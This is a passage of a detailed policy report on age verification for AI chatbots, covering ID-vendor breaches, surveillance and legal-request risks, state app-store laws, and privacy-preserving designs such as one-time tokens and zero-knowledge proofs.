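A vendor's clients may not know what data it holds. IDScan listed the casino company Caesars Entertainment as a client in September 2026, but Caesars told Krebs on Security that it had stopped using VeriScan in February 2025 and had not authorised IDScan to keep data from its accounts. IDScan told Caesars that the incident should not affect it.

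### Why these cases do not give a breach rate

Someone deciding whether to upload a licence might reasonably want to know the chance that it will leak. In principle, the calculation is simple:

breach rate = documents stolen ÷ documents checked

The available figures for IDScan don't give a breach rate. The company performs about 21 million checks a month, or roughly 250 million a year. Its own lower estimate of 13 million victims is about 5% of a year's checks, while the sellers' figure of 153 million licences is about 61%. But the stolen scans may come from more or less than one year, and one figure counts people while the other counts records.

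Better numbers from IDScan would not be enough to calculate a fair rate, because the company is on the list only because someone stole data from it. A fair rate would also include the checks at every vendor that lost nothing, and few vendors publish how many checks they make. It would also have to include thefts that nobody has noticed. IDScan says it learned of its own breach only around 1 September, from the FBI and others, after an intruder had had access for five months.

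Some reported breaches may also be smaller than they look, or may have happened at a different organization from the one named. Researchers reported in 2026 that an exposed database linked to the vendor IDMerit held a billion records. IDMerit told Biometric Update that it does not own, control or store customer data, and that the ethical hacker who contacted it had found a problem with independent data sources. Leaving this incident out might omit the largest breach on the list, but a billion records would far outnumber those in every other case.

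An average breach rate would also be of little use to a chatbot user, because vendors keep documents for such different periods. To compare vendors, a researcher would need to know how many documents each one held, how long it kept them, and every incident it had suffered.

### What can happen to the people in the files

A driver's licence is useful to a criminal because many businesses accept it as proof of identity. Larry Baldwin of the security firm Cybera, who found his own licence on Nexus, told Krebs on Security that people commonly use one to open new lines of credit. A thief can also try to take over an existing account by telling the bank that they have lost access and sending a picture of the licence. A reader who commented on Krebs's story said this happened to their bank account, which had two-factor authentication. Nobody has verified the comment or connected it to IDScan, but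 Nexus sold everything a thief would need to use this method.

The infrared and ultraviolet images add another danger because they show hidden security features that document readers check. Experts told Krebs that a stolen set could serve as a template for forgeries designed to pass automated checks. A phone photograph taken during an online check doesn't capture these features, so it would be less useful to someone who stole it from a chatbot's vendor. It might still work on other online services that accept a photograph of a licence, unless those services also compare it with a live face.

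A leaked licence can be enough to endanger someone in hiding, because it connects a face with a name and usually a home address. Baldwin pointed to people who have fled domestic violence and to protected witnesses with new identities. Even if they change their names again, they can't change their faces enough to defeat modern image-matching software. An abuser with an old photograph could search a stolen collection for the same face and find the new name. Credit monitoring, the usual remedy after a breach, doesn't prevent this.

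Nexus also offered the licences of Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, an assistant director of the FBI and other senior officials. Foreign intelligence services could use such records to find where officials live or to work out their movements from the timestamps.

The Joint Economic Committee (2026), in a report by its Democratic minority, estimated that four large breaches at data brokers over a decade had cost American consumers more than $20 billion. *Four Data Broker Breaches Cost U.S. Consumers $20BN Over a Decade* (Willing, 2026) explains that the committee started from the number of exposed people likely to suffer identity theft. The figure is therefore a model's estimate, not a sum of recorded losses, and data brokers hold different information from ID-checking companies. Still, it suggests that small average losses add up to a very large total when a breach affects tens of millions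 of people.

### What lawmakers have asked the vendors

On 23 November 2026, four senators and two House members, from both parties, wrote to the heads of IDScan, Persona, CLEAR, Intellicheck and ID.me. They asked how each company collects, stores, shares and protects Americans' data, whether it sells that data, and whether it had suffered a breach involving government IDs in the past year. The answers about breaches would be especially useful because the public now learns of them largely from journalists and criminals.

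The lawmakers urged the companies to collect, keep and share less data and to look for flaws in their own systems. They also recommended "zero-trust" designs, which check every request for data, even from inside the company's network. Such a design might have limited what someone could take with one stolen support login. The lawmakers did not accuse Persona or the other three companies of losing any data, and their letter is not binding.

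CLEAR said its service is optional, that members can delete their data and that it does not sell biometric or sensitive personal data. ID.me said it consistently meets the federal government's security standards and never sells users' information. Persona declined to comment, and IDScan and Intellicheck did not respond, according to Otto (2026), in *Bipartisan lawmakers press ID verification companies on Nexus breach*. The companies were dealing with a journalist, so they may tell Congress more.

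### Does AI make these thefts easier?

The lawmakers also warned that criminals could use AI to exploit "zero-day" flaws, which the software's maker doesn't yet know about. Finding such a flaw and using it to move through a well-protected network has usually taken scarce experts a lot of time. If AI can do that work with little expert time, criminals can attack many more companies, including small vendors that were previously not worth the effort.

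None of the five incidents is known to have required AI, although Smalley's article about the letter described hacks enabled by AI as increasingly common and devastating. Tea's storage had no password, AU10TIX's login details were already online, and the Discord intruders say they used a support agent's account. At first, AI may matter most by helping attackers find mistakes like these at hundreds of companies at once. Vendors can use the same tools to find their own mistakes, but one serious mistake left unfixed is enough for a thief to steal data.

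## Can age checks be used to watch people?

An age check can expose someone even if the data is never stolen. A vendor that has seen a user's licence knows that a named person uses a particular chatbot. If anyone matches that record to the account, the account's stored conversations about health, sex, politics or crime are also linked to that person's legal name.

An email address or credit card already links many accounts to a name, so an age check reveals little more about a paying subscriber's identity. It reveals the most about someone who uses a free account and a spare email address to keep their name separate from their account.

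### What the operator can work out

OpenAI never sees the licence, but it may receive the user's birth date from Persona, which greatly narrows down who the user could be. In a town of 100,000 people whose birth dates are spread evenly over 80 years, about three residents share each date. An IP address often reveals the user's rough location, and a job mentioned in a chat could be enough to identify the user among those three.

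There is no evidence that OpenAI uses birth dates to identify people. Most users already typed one in when they signed up, but a verified date is more useful for identifying someone because it is rarely false. Confirming only that a user is over 18 would avoid this problem, and OpenAI needs no more than that for an adult.

Anthropic can directly link users' identities to their use of Claude because it can open the records at Persona. According to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026), a policy in force since July lets Anthropic ask for an ID, a selfie and a face template. A spokesperson said the policy applies to a small group of users whose accounts Anthropic has flagged but not banned. The check gives them a way to appeal, but it also means the people who must identify themselves are those whose use of Claude has already attracted attention.

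### Vendors and advertisers

A vendor with many clients could link a person's accounts across many services. According to *Wer dein Gesicht scannt, wenn du dich online verifizierst* (Vorkul, 2026), more than 4,000 companies use Persona, including Etsy, LinkedIn, Reddit and Roblox, and it passed a billion checks last year. If Persona kept and compared all these records, it could tell, for example, that the same woman sells on Etsy, looks for work on LinkedIn and wanted the adult version of ChatGPT.

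Nobody has shown that age checks are used to watch people. Rick Song, Persona's chief executive, told the security researcher celeste by email that Persona's contracts allow clients to keep data only for legal or audit reasons or to fight fraud (celeste, 2026, *the watchers, pt. 2*). The fraud exception matters most here, because recognising one face under several names means comparing records that would otherwise stay separate.

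An operator can sell ads targeted by users' verified ages without giving advertisers any data, so a law that only bans the sale of age-check data wouldn't prevent this. New York's law would, because from January it bars any use of the data other than checking age. The GDPR also limits reuse for new purposes. Elsewhere, users may have to rely on the company's own terms. OpenAI says it uses the birth date only as its privacy policy describes, but a company can change its policy.

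German law requires online services to let people use them anonymously or under a pseudonym where this is feasible and reasonable. Lueks and colleagues think age checks that force people to open accounts may conflict with this requirement.

### What police and courts need

OpenAI (2025) describes the legal process it expects governments to follow when they request user data. US authorities need at least a subpoena for account data, which would presumably include a birth date, and a warrant for conversations. For users in Ireland and most of the rest of Europe, Irish authorities need a judge's order, and foreign police have to go through diplomatic or similar channels. OpenAI may disclose data without legal process if it believes someone is in danger of death or serious injury. It tells users before it discloses their data, unless the law forbids it or the case is exceptional.

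The first known federal warrant for ChatGPT data became public in October 2025. Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, explains that an undercover agent had been talking to the administrator of several sites that hosted child sexual abuse material. The administrator told the agent about some of his ChatGPT prompts and the replies. Agents then asked OpenAI for the name, address, payment data and other conversations of the user who had typed those prompts.

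Pfefferkorn thinks this warrant was properly limited to one suspect, but worries about broader warrants covering everyone who entered a certain prompt. Those could include people who had asked about a protest or an abortion. OpenAI's policy requires a request to identify the account unambiguously, which should rule out most such requests if the company follows it.

Government requests to OpenAI have grown about elevenfold in 18 months, according to the company's reports for late 2024 and late 2025 and its *Trust & transparency* page.

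| Period | Account data | Conversations | Emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |

In the second half of 2025, OpenAI handed over conversations from 84 accounts, which is still a tiny number for a service with hundreds of millions of users. Anthropic received only 22 requests for data in the same six months, two of them for conversations.

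It is less certain that the law itself requires a warrant. Pfefferkorn (2026) argues in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that it does, because prompts and replies count as the contents of electronic communications under the Stored Communications Act. Federal agents have so far acted as if they need a warrant. But xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, promises only to require "appropriate legal process such as a subpoena, court order, or warrant".

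A subpoena would probably be enough to get a licence held by a vendor, because the licence is not a conversation. This could help investigators who have a person's name and want to find their chats. In its instructions for civil cases, OpenAI (2026) warns that it may be unable to find an account from a name, address, phone number or IP address alone. If a vendor still had the licence, filed under the operator's reference number for the account, that record could connect the name to the account.

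The same instructions apply to a spouse in a divorce or an employer in a lawsuit. They need a subpoena or order issued or recognised by a Californian court. OpenAI may refuse if they have not first tried to get the data from the user. If the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots, it generally prevents the operator from giving conversations to private litigants at all, though a court can still order the user to produce them.

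### The Persona exposure of February 2026

On 16 February 2026, celeste and two other researchers reported finding 53 megabytes of readable source code, in 2,456 files, on a Persona test site. They had not needed to break in. According to the account of Persona's director of security in *Post-incident review* (Harris, 2026), an engineer had set up the site 12 days earlier and left its source maps public. Source maps turn the compressed code that a browser downloads back into the form programmers wrote. Persona took the site down about three hours after the researchers' post.

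The code was for the interface, not the servers behind it. Harris says it contained no customer data or passwords, and that any browser that opens Persona's dashboard already downloads the same code in a less readable form. The researchers did not claim to have found anyone's documents.

The code listed 269 kinds of check that Persona's software can run, L33tz reported in *Hackers Expose Age-Verification Software Powering Surveillance Web*. They include comparing a selfie with photographs of politicians and of people on watchlists, looking for a "suspicious entity" in the selfie, and searching for bad press in 14 categories such as terrorism and espionage. The interface also has forms for reporting suspicious transactions to the US and Canadian governments. L33tz called this nothing spectacular for software that banks buy to screen for money laundering.

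Song told Gioino (2026), in *Discord distances itself from Peter Thiel–backed verification software*, that the 269 checks are optional and that a client doesn't necessarily need them all. This is plausible, because companies often give every client the same interface and switch features on or off. Nobody has shown that Persona ran the watchlist or politician comparisons on people who were proving their age. Some of the coverage went further than the code supports. L33tz wrote that the software performs all 269 checks once a user verifies, and Techdirt's *Hackers Expose the Massive Surveillance Stack Hiding Inside Your "Age Verification" Check* (2026) told readers that proving their age for voice chat had left "a permanent risk score somewhere".

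Public records of security certificates show that Persona had run a service called "openai-watchlistdb" since November 2023. celeste says this was 18 months before OpenAI told users about any identity checks. celeste could confirm that the service existed but not how it worked. Song confirmed that it compared names, birth dates and countries with public sanctions and warning lists. He said it used no face data, stored nothing and had no list of its own, and that Persona sent no OpenAI data to the two governments' financial-crime agencies. Persona therefore screened people for OpenAI, but no one has shown that it did so because they had taken an age check.

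Song also said that, across all Persona's clients, more than 99% of matches on such lists are false alarms. He gave this as a reason to add face comparison, which can clear innocent people faster. It is also a good reason not to extend the screening to people who only want to prove their age.

The test site's name, onyx, also caused alarm because ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, had bought a surveillance product called ONYX. Persona said its engineer had named the site after a Pokémon. The researchers found no reference to ICE in the code, and Persona says it doesn't work with any federal agency, although it was seeking the approval it would need to work with one. Some Persona staff received violent threats.

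Song answered six of 18 questions fully and three partly, by celeste's count. He did not explain what makes a selfie "suspicious" or say whether police can obtain data on people whom a client rejects after Persona screens them.

Discord had tested Persona in the UK in January. Both companies told Gioino that the arrangement had ended before the researchers found the files. Discord's technology chief explained in *Getting Global Age Assurance Right* that Persona had not met Discord's new rule on keeping face estimation on the device.

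### Do adults stay away?

Vorkul describes a woman who had sold sewing patterns on Etsy for three years. She had once sent Etsy a copy of her driving licence without much worry, but when the site asked for a photo of her ID and a live selfie this year, she stopped immediately.

The best figures on how often people avoid age checks come from pornography sites. *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (Lang et al., 2025) found that in US states that had introduced age checks, Google searches for the largest site that obeyed the laws, Pornhub, fell by 51%. Searches for the largest site that ignored them rose by 48%, and searches for VPNs rose by 24%. However, Pornhub blocked visitors from most of these states rather than check their ages, so much of the fall reflects the block. Louisiana is a better test because Pornhub did check ages there, and its owner said traffic fell by about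 80%. Some of the missing visitors were minors, and others presumably used a VPN, but it is hard to believe that most adults showed their ID.

Chatbot users may react less strongly, since many of them need the service for work and can often keep a restricted version without proof. They may also keep using the service but say less, which is harder to measure. The nearest evidence is Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016), which tracked traffic to 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects. Traffic fell by about a fifth after the public learned in June 2013 how much the US government was monitoring online. A person who has just photographed a licence for a chatbot's vendor has a more concrete reason to leave out a question about drugs or an affair than those readers had to avoid an article, since they hadn't shown anyone an ID.

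Surveys such as the Australian one, in which most adults were comfortable with using an official ID, suggest less concern than Discord's users showed when the company announced its global checks in February. Redact's *Discord Delays Global Age Verification to H2 2026* claims that deletions through its own tool rose by 350%. Redact sells that tool and gives no totals, so the figure is weak evidence, but users were angry enough that Discord postponed the launch.

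### People whose documents don't fit

OpenAI lists passports, driver's licences, national ID cards, residency permits and employment authorization cards as common examples of what Persona accepts. The document must not have expired, so an 80-year-old who let her licence lapse when she stopped driving may have nothing to upload. She can use a selfie instead, unless Persona asks for an ID as well.

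A trans man whose licence shows his former name and a photo from before his transition could fail the face comparison, and might then have to explain why to a support agent. Even if he passes, the vendor has seen a former name that his chatbot account may never have contained. In the 2015 U.S. Transgender Survey, which had 27,715 respondents, 68% said that none of their IDs showed both the name and the gender they preferred. Some will have changed their documents since. OpenAI already lets users cover the ID number. Letting them cover the name too would help keep former names private, though it might make forgeries harder to spot.

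Passing an age check may itself put migrants at risk. Someone whose residency permit has lapsed may have only a foreign passport, and may not want a US company to hold a record of it alongside a recent photograph. Persona says it does not work with ICE, but an agency can subpoena a company that doesn't work with it. Pfefferkorn notes that federal agents had already used WhatsApp user data in an immigration-related investigation. A migrant who stays with the teenage version of ChatGPT avoids the risk but is treated as a child.

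### How much do the safeguards help?

Regulators rely mainly on purpose limits, such as New York's. These should deter a large company from selling age-check data or using it for advertising, since the fines are substantial and an employee could report the misuse. They offer little protection against a warrant or subpoena, because a company's promise to use data only for age checks doesn't excuse it from a valid court order.

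An audit could settle the question that the Persona case left open, if the auditor inspected which of the 269 checks were switched on for each client and published the answer. Ordinary security certification doesn't include this, and it covers only the systems that the assessors examined. The exposed site, for example, was new and separate from the one that Persona had put through the federal government's security assessment.

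Separating the vendor from the operator helps more. Discord says that it learns only a user's age group and that its vendors cannot connect an identity to a Discord account. If that is true, an investigator needs data from both companies to link a person to an account. But a court could order each company to hand over its records, which the investigator could then try to match by time or IP address.

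Deleting identity data quickly is the strongest of these protections against courts and police, because a vendor cannot hand over a licence it no longer has. However, investigators can stop the deletion if they act in time. If US authorities request it, OpenAI will preserve a user's data for 90 days, and for another 90 if they ask again. In its policy, OpenAI doesn't mention the data Persona holds.

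## Can a device, app store or third party vouch for age?

A chatbot operator can avoid collecting a user's licence if a party it trusts vouches for the user's age. This statement, called an attestation, gives the operator only an age range, although the party making it learns who the user is. Because the operator never receives the licence, it cannot lose it or hand it to the police.

Persona's age check for ChatGPT is already a partial example of third-party vouching, since OpenAI never sees the user's licence. But Persona learns which service the user wants, and the next chatbot may ask for the licence again. Each of the main alternatives, which are age signals from phones, reusable tokens and the "double-blind" model promoted by French regulators, is meant to solve at least one of these problems.

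### California's age signal

California's Digital Age Assurance Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature passed it in 2025 and amended it in September 2026. Under the amended text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1856* (2026), a signal reaches a chatbot in four steps:

1. When someone sets up a phone or computer, the operating system asks an adult for the birth date or age of the device's main user.
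2. The operating system converts the answer into one of four ranges: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over.
3. When the user downloads a chatbot app and opens it, the app must request the range from the operating system or the app store.
4. The operator uses the range to comply with other laws, such as SB 1119.

Apple or Google learns the user's birth date or age and which app asked for the age signal, though it already knows what the user downloads because it runs the app store. The chatbot operator learns only which of four age ranges the user falls in, which is at most two bits of information, compared with about fifteen for a birth date. No vendor is involved, and nobody submits a face scan or a licence.

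The signal can still reveal more than an age range. The Act lets developers request it again periodically, and a developer who requested it every day would learn a teenager's exact birth date when the range changed from 16–17 to 18 and over. Developers must also request the signal for apps that don't need it, so the developer of a calculator app finds out that a user is 13 to 15. Developers may not share the signal for purposes the Act doesn't require, but many more companies will know which of their users are children.

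A developer that receives a signal counts as knowing the user's age range, even if it ignores the signal. For a chatbot, the signal can therefore trigger the duties that state laws impose when a user is known to be a minor. The attorney general can seek up to $2,500 per affected child for a negligent violation and $7,500 for an intentional one. Developers that try in good faith to comply are not liable for a wrong signal.

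However, a developer that has "clear and convincing" information that the signal is wrong must rely on that information instead. The developer of a chatbot is far more likely to have such information than the developer of a calculator, because a user may mention being in eighth grade. The Act doesn't specify whether operators must search conversations for such clues.

Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, the Act's author, calls the approach "privacy-first" in her office's *Asm. Wicks' Bill to Protect Kids Online Passes Assembly with Bipartisan Support* (2025). EFF considers the Act unconstitutional and objects that it would block young people from lawful speech. The Act doesn't tell apps to block anyone, but it triggers other laws that may lead them to do so.

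### When the signal is wrong or missing

The operating system doesn't have to verify the age. It reports an age range based solely on what the account holder entered, according to the law firm Kelley Drye's *California Takes Action on Youth Online Safety*. A 12-year-old who sets up a phone alone can therefore claim to be 30, and every app will receive the adult signal.

This moves self-declaration from the chatbot to the device. It should work somewhat better there, because a parent often sets up a child's first phone and has no reason to lie. The child also can't give each new app a different birth date. But it does little for children whose parents don't get involved.

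Shared devices are a second weakness. The signal describes the main user, so a girl who borrows her father's tablet looks like an adult, and he looks like a child when he borrows hers. The Act imposes no liability when someone other than the main user uses a shared device. That is fair to operators, but the girl still gets the adult version of the chatbot.

Browsers leave the largest gap for chatbots. ZwillGen's *California Takes the Lead on AI 'Companion Chatbot' Regulation* (2025) pointed out that the original Act tied the developer's duty to an app that someone downloads and launches, so the developer of a web-only chatbot had no duty to request an age signal. The law firm advised operators to apply an app's signal to the same user's web account. The 2026 amendments make this explicit by deeming a developer that has received a signal to know the user's age range on its own website too.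 But a teenager who uses the chatbot only in a browser still produces no signal.

The amended Act also exempts operating systems whose licences let anyone copy, change and redistribute them, such as most versions of Linux. Lueks and colleagues warned in March that system-wide age rules could endanger open-source software. The exemption addresses that concern, but it adds another group of users whose devices may not send an age signal.

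### How do Texas and Utah differ?

Texas and Utah require app stores to verify users' ages and get a parent's consent before a minor downloads an app, buys one or makes a purchase inside it. A chatbot's operator receives the user's age range and learns whether a parent has consented. *App Store Accountability Act Comparison Chart* (Hales, 2026) lists similar laws in Louisiana and Alabama.

Texas's SB 2420 requires app stores to use "commercially reasonable" methods to check age when someone opens an account, and to verify that the adult giving consent has legal authority over the child. Hales expects this to make apps harder for minors to reach. It could also lead stores to collect birth certificates or custody papers, which reveal more about a family than a licence does.

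Utah's requirements take effect on 6 May 2027. For a minor, the age check must include a parent's statement of the child's age. The Utah Legislature's *Utah App Store Accountability Act Amendments* (2026) limits routine requests for the age range to one every 12 months, so an app that makes only routine requests could at best narrow a teenager's birthday to a one-year window. App stores may collect only the data they need to check ages, obtain consent and keep compliance records, but the text sets no deadline for deleting it.

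The amended law also covers apps that come preinstalled on a phone, which probably includes many built-in AI assistants. Texas has no such provision, so its rules may not cover a preinstalled chatbot.

Utah's law has weaker enforcement than its duties suggest. Only minors and their parents can sue under it, for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Read literally, it lets them sue an app store for holding a minor to a contract without a parent's consent, misleading parents or sharing age data, but not for failure to check ages alone.

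### What have the courts decided?

CCIA, a trade association whose members include Apple and Google, challenged both laws. In its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), CCIA objected that Utah requires proof of age before anyone can download an app. It dropped the Utah case in April 2026 after the state delayed and amended its law. According to McDermott's *Effort to invalidate original Utah App Store Act voluntarily dismissed*, companies may now have to wait until a family sues before they can challenge the law again.

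In December 2025, Judge Robert Pitman blocked Texas's App Store Accountability Act (SB 2420) days before it was due to take effect. Fox Rothschild's *Texas Federal Court Enjoins Texas App Store Accountability Act* (2025) quotes him comparing the law to requiring every bookstore to check every customer's age at the door, then requiring a parent's consent before a child could enter and again before the child could buy a book.

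In June 2026, a federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, let Texas enforce the law while the appeal continues. In *Students Engaged in Advancing Texas v. Paxton* (2026), two of the three judges reasoned that app listings propose commercial transactions, even for free apps, because users give their data in exchange. Commercial speech gets less protection, so they concluded that intermediate scrutiny applies at most and Texas needs only a "reasonable fit" between the law and its goals. The third judge agreed with the result but didn't join this reasoning.

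The Supreme Court declined on 6 July to block Texas from enforcing SB 2420, according to ABC News' *Supreme Court won't block state from enforcing age verification law* (2026). Texas can therefore enforce the law for now, but neither order is a final ruling that it is constitutional. CCIA's *Litigation to Protect Free Speech and Interstate Commerce* lists Texas's reply brief, filed in July, as the latest step in the case.

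The bookstore comparison works best as an objection to the law's breadth, since most apps contain nothing harmful to children. The appeals court answered that the state is regulating a sale. If that reasoning is upheld, it will help states that put age checks in app stores, but it would help much less with a law such as New York's, which restricts what a chatbot may say after the user has installed it.

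### Apple's and Google's interfaces

Apple and Google published interfaces for developers before these laws took effect. Apple's Declared Age Range interface, introduced in 2025, lets a developer specify age thresholds for an app, such as 13, 16 and 18. The phone returns a range, such as 16 to 17, and indicates whether the user or a parent supplied the age. Apple originally designed it so that families could refuse to share the range. This protects privacy, but when a family refuses, the developer still doesn't know whether the user is a child.

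Google's Play Age Signals interface gives app developers a user's age range and a status that shows, for example, whether Google has verified that the user is an adult or whether a parent supervises the account. For supervised accounts, it also provides an installation ID so that Google can tell the developer when a parent withdraws consent.

A chatbot operator can use these labels to accept a declared age for ordinary use but require a verified one for riskier features. California's Act requires only the age range, so an operator that receives only what the Act requires can't make this distinction.

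### Reusable tokens

A user can also prove their age once to an age-check provider and reuse the result on other services. The provider checks a licence or face, then gives the user's device a token, a short digital statement such as "over 18". It signs the token with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if any character of the statement has been changed.

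When a chatbot asks for proof of age, the device sends the token. The operator learns that a provider it trusts has confirmed the user's age, but never sees the licence. Someone who uses five services with age limits uploads the licence once instead of five times.

If the chatbot has to contact the provider each time to check that a person's token is still valid, the provider can build a list of the services that person uses. The provider doesn't learn of the visit when it happens if the chatbot can check the token's signature by itself.

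Even a token that discloses only an age range can be used to track or identify the user if it has a serial number or other unique content. That content is the same wherever the user presents the token, so a companion app and a dating site could compare their records and discover that they have a customer in common. The provider could also look up the number and supply the user's name.

### One-time tokens issued in batches

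A provider can issue each user many single-use tokens with different numbers, so that two services never see the same token. If a woman uses token 4471 at a chatbot and token 9026 at a dating site, the two sites cannot tell from the numbers that the same person used both. Lueks and colleagues call this verifier unlinkability.

But the provider knows that it issued both numbers to her. If the chatbot company has recorded that token 4471 opened a certain account, the two companies can attach her name to the account by comparing lists. Lueks and colleagues therefore conclude that tokens issued in batches protect privacy less well than credentials that even the issuer cannot trace.

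A provider could delete its list of numbers after issuing them, but users would have to trust that it had. Proofs that the provider cannot match to users, even if it keeps every record, require different cryptography.

Batches of tokens suit chatbots better than pornography sites. A site without accounts may need a new token at every visit, and each time the user requests more, the provider learns how quickly they use them. A chatbot can record "over 18" in the user's account and needs only one token, unless a law such as the GUARD Act requires it to repeat the check.

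One-time tokens also make one kind of cheating easier. An 18-year-old who gets 30 tokens but needs only one could give the rest to classmates, and the services that accepted them couldn't tell that they were all issued to the same person. The provider can prevent simple copying by tying each token to a secret key inside the user's phone, but it can't stop the 18-year-old from lending someone the phone.

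### The double-blind model

France's data protection regulator, CNIL, and its media regulator, Arcom, have promoted a model that hides the site being visited from the age-check provider and the user's identity from the site. Arcom's 2024 technical standard requires pornography sites to offer at least one method of this kind. The standard doesn't cover chatbots, but chatbot companies could use the same method.

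For a chatbot, it could work as follows:

1. The chatbot asks the user's device for proof that the user is over 18.
2. The device asks a provider that already knows the user, such as a bank, for a signed statement, without naming the chatbot.
3. The bank confirms the age from its records and returns the statement to the device.
4. The device passes it to the chatbot, which checks the signature.

The bank learns that its customer wanted proof of age, and the chatbot's operator learns that an approved provider considers the user an adult. Only the user's device holds both the user's name and the chatbot the proof was for. Knowing which bank signed the proof would narrow down who the user is. A prototype that CNIL presented in 2022 used a form of signature that hides the bank's identity too.

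The basic "double-blind" design is less private than its name suggests. If the bank signs a statement with a unique number, it can match that number with the chatbot's records, just as with one-time tokens. Even without a number, the timing could link the bank's record to the chatbot's if a statement is issued at 21:04:10 and received at 21:04:12. Lueks and colleagues argue that this leak cannot be removed completely when the check and the visit happen together. Collecting tokens in advance and storing them on the phone makes matching by time much harder.

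The table compares what the records reveal in each design.

| Design | Does the checker know which chatbot the user wants? | Can two services recognise the same user from the proof? | Can the checker and the chatbot match records if they cooperate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate vendor check for each service | Yes | Not from a yes-or-no result | Yes |
| Device or app-store signal | Usually, from downloads or requests | Not from the age range | Usually, by time or payment records |
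| Reusable token with a fixed number | Only if it confirms each use | Yes | Yes |
| One-time tokens passed through the user's device | No | Not from the token | Yes, by serial number |

### Fewer copies, but more power for a few companies

Checking every adult once reduces the number of stored documents only if adults would otherwise average more than one check each. Suppose a state has one million adults, and 200,000 of them each use two services that require a licence. Separate checks would produce 400,000 uploads, while an app store that required a licence from every adult would collect one million. If every adult used five such services, the app store would replace five million uploads with one million.

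Texas's law therefore makes more sense as data protection if age checks become common than if only a few services need them. The real number of document uploads may be much lower, since app stores can use other methods, and Apple and Google already hold many customers' names and payment details. California doesn't ask for documents, which avoids the problem but makes the age less reliable.

The app-store laws also give Apple and Google much more control over who can use the internet. After the Supreme Court's order, Stanciuc (2026), in *Supreme Court won't block Texas app-store age check*, described Texas as turning the two companies into "the internet's age gate". If an app store mistakes an adult for a child, that person could have trouble with every new app, whereas an error by one chatbot's vendor affects only that service.

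Google also makes Gemini, so when one of its phones vouches for a Gemini user's age, Google is both the checker and the chatbot operator. The division of knowledge then depends on Google keeping its own records apart. On this point, California's Act addresses unfair competition more than privacy. Operating system providers and app stores must treat their own apps at least as strictly as other companies' apps, and may not use data they get from rivals under the Act to compete with those rivals.

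A token system can spread this power among banks, government agencies and competing vendors, but only if chatbots accept tokens from many of them. Even then, Lueks and colleagues warn that people with the right national ID could prove their age privately, while foreign visitors would have to give up far more data and some people couldn't get in at all.

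## What can a zero-knowledge proof of age hide?

One-time tokens stop two websites from recognising the same user, but a provider that keeps the token numbers can still trace the user. Zero-knowledge proofs prevent this. They are easiest to understand by starting with a simpler method that hides a person's exact age but not their visits.

### Hiding an age with a chain of hashes

A hash function, written H, turns any input into a fixed-length string that looks random. A phone can compute it almost instantly, but nobody knows a practical way to work out the input from the output. H³⁰(*s*) means hashing *s*, then hashing the result, and so on, 30 times in all.

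Suppose a woman is 30. The issuer, meaning the organisation that checks her age and vouches for it, picks a long random secret *s*, hashes it 30 times to get *c* = H³⁰(*s*), and signs *c*. It gives *s*, *c* and the signature to her phone. A chatbot operator can then check that she is at least 18:

1. Her phone hashes the secret 12 times to get *p* = H¹²(*s*), and sends *p* with the signed *c*.
2. The operator checks the issuer's signature on *c*.
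3. The operator hashes *p* another 18 times and checks that the result is *c*.

The check succeeds because H¹⁸(*p*) = H¹⁸(H¹²(*s*)) = H³⁰(*s*) = *c*. A 16-year-old's phone would hold *c* = H¹⁶(*s*). To pass, it would need a value that produces *c* after 18 hashes, and finding one would mean reversing the hash function twice, starting from *s*.

The operator does not learn that the woman is 30. A 50-year-old's phone would send H³²(*s*), which looks just as random, and the operator would still do 18 hashes. The secret has to be long, because an operator that could guess *s* could count the hashes between *s* and the value the phone sent.

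However, *c* and its signature are the same wherever she goes, so they link her visits just as a reusable token's serial number would. Anyone who copies *p* and the signed *c* can also present them as their own.

### What a zero-knowledge proof adds

With a zero-knowledge proof, the phone never sends the signed value. It holds a credential, which is a signed digital record that includes her birth date, and it convinces the operator of the following:

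- An approved issuer signed the credential.
- The credential has not expired.
- The birth date in it is on or before the cutoff, which on 5 December 2026 is 5 December 2008.

The operator sees neither the credential nor the signature. The proof also looks different each time, so two websites have no *c* to compare.

Cryptographers require such a proof to be complete, sound and zero-knowledge. Completeness means that an adult with a valid credential passes. Soundness means that somebody without one has only a negligible chance of passing. Zero knowledge means that the operator learns only that the statement is true. A proof meets this last requirement if the operator could have made up a realistic record of the exchange without the user, because such a record cannot contain any of her secrets.

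Schnorr's protocol, one of the simplest examples, proves that someone knows a secret number *x*. The public knows *y* = *g*ˣ, where all results are remainders after division by a fixed prime. With a prime of 23, *g* = 2 and *x* = 7, the public value *y* is 13. The exchange goes like this:

1. The phone picks a random number, say 4, and sends *t* = 2⁴ = 16.
2. The operator sends a random challenge, say *e* = 3.
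3. The phone replies with *z* = 4 + 3 × 7 = 25, which it can shorten to 3 because powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps here.
4. The operator checks that 2ᶻ equals *t* × *y*ᵉ. Both sides come to 8.

Someone who knows *x* can answer any challenge. Anyone who could answer two different challenges after sending the same *t* could subtract one answer from the other and calculate *x*, so someone who doesn't know *x* can prepare for only one challenge. Their chance of passing is one in eleven in this toy version and negligible with numbers of realistic size. The operator could have made the same record alone by choosing *e* = 3 and *z* = 3 and then calculating *t* = 16, so it learns nothing about *x* from the record.

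An age proof applies the same idea to a much longer statement. Online, the phone usually computes the challenge itself by hashing its first message with a fresh random number from the website. The hashing lets the phone send the whole proof at once, and the random number prevents anyone from recording the proof and reusing it.

### Credentials made for the purpose, and Google's alternative

In the early 2000s, Jan Camenisch and Anna Lysyanskaya designed a signature especially for such proofs. The signature on a birth date *m* consists of three numbers, *A*, *e* and *v*, that satisfy

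*Z* = *A*ᵉ × *R*ᵐ × *S*ᵛ

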